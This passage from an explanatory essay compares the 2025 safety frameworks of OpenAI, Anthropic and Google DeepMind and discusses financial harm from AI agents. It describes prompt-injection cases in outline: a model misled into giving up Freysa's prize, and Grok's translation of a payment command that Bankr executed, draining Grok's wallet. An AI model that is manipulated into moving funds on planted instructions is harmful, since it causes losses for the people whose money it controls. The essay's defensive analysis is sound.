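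The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities that trigger stricter precautions. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic had them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. The companies revise these documents often, so the current lists may differ.

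None of the three had a separate threshold for ordinary financial loss or for interaction among many agents. OpenAI's definition of severe harm included economic damage, but only in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The agent tokens that Yu and colleagues studied were worth a little over $3 billion at their peak. A model that could find flaws in smart contracts and use them to steal on a large scale would more likely fall under the thresholds for cyberattacks.

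There is a good case for leaving smaller losses out of a framework of this kind, which can lead a company to delay a model or restrict who may use it. That would be an extreme response to a $100,000 theft. A threshold based on whether a model can use a wallet would also be nearly useless, because most current models can if a developer supplies the tools. Better ways for companies to deal with fraud and theft include banning fraud in their usage policies, closing the accounts of people who commit it and testing how well their models resist prompt injection. Better resistance would probably have protected Freysa's prize, since the winner had to mislead the model.

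A company can test its model thoroughly and still miss a danger that appears only when someone connects it to another system. Before the theft from Grok's wallet, separate tests of Grok and Bankr might have found nothing wrong. Grok's translation would have been harmless from a chatbot without a payment tool, and Bankr acted on instructions from the account linked to the wallet, as its developers intended. Allen and colleagues argue that defences inside the model will prove inadequate as agents gain more access to infrastructure, and that developers must also secure the systems around it.

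An AI company can test groups of its own agents, but it can't test every product that outsiders might connect to its model, and it may not know about them. Bankr, for instance, created Grok's wallet automatically. Bankr's developers knew about both systems and controlled the payments, so they were in the best position to find the flaw. They could have put a few dollars in a test wallet, asked Grok to translate a payment command and watched what their software did with the reply.
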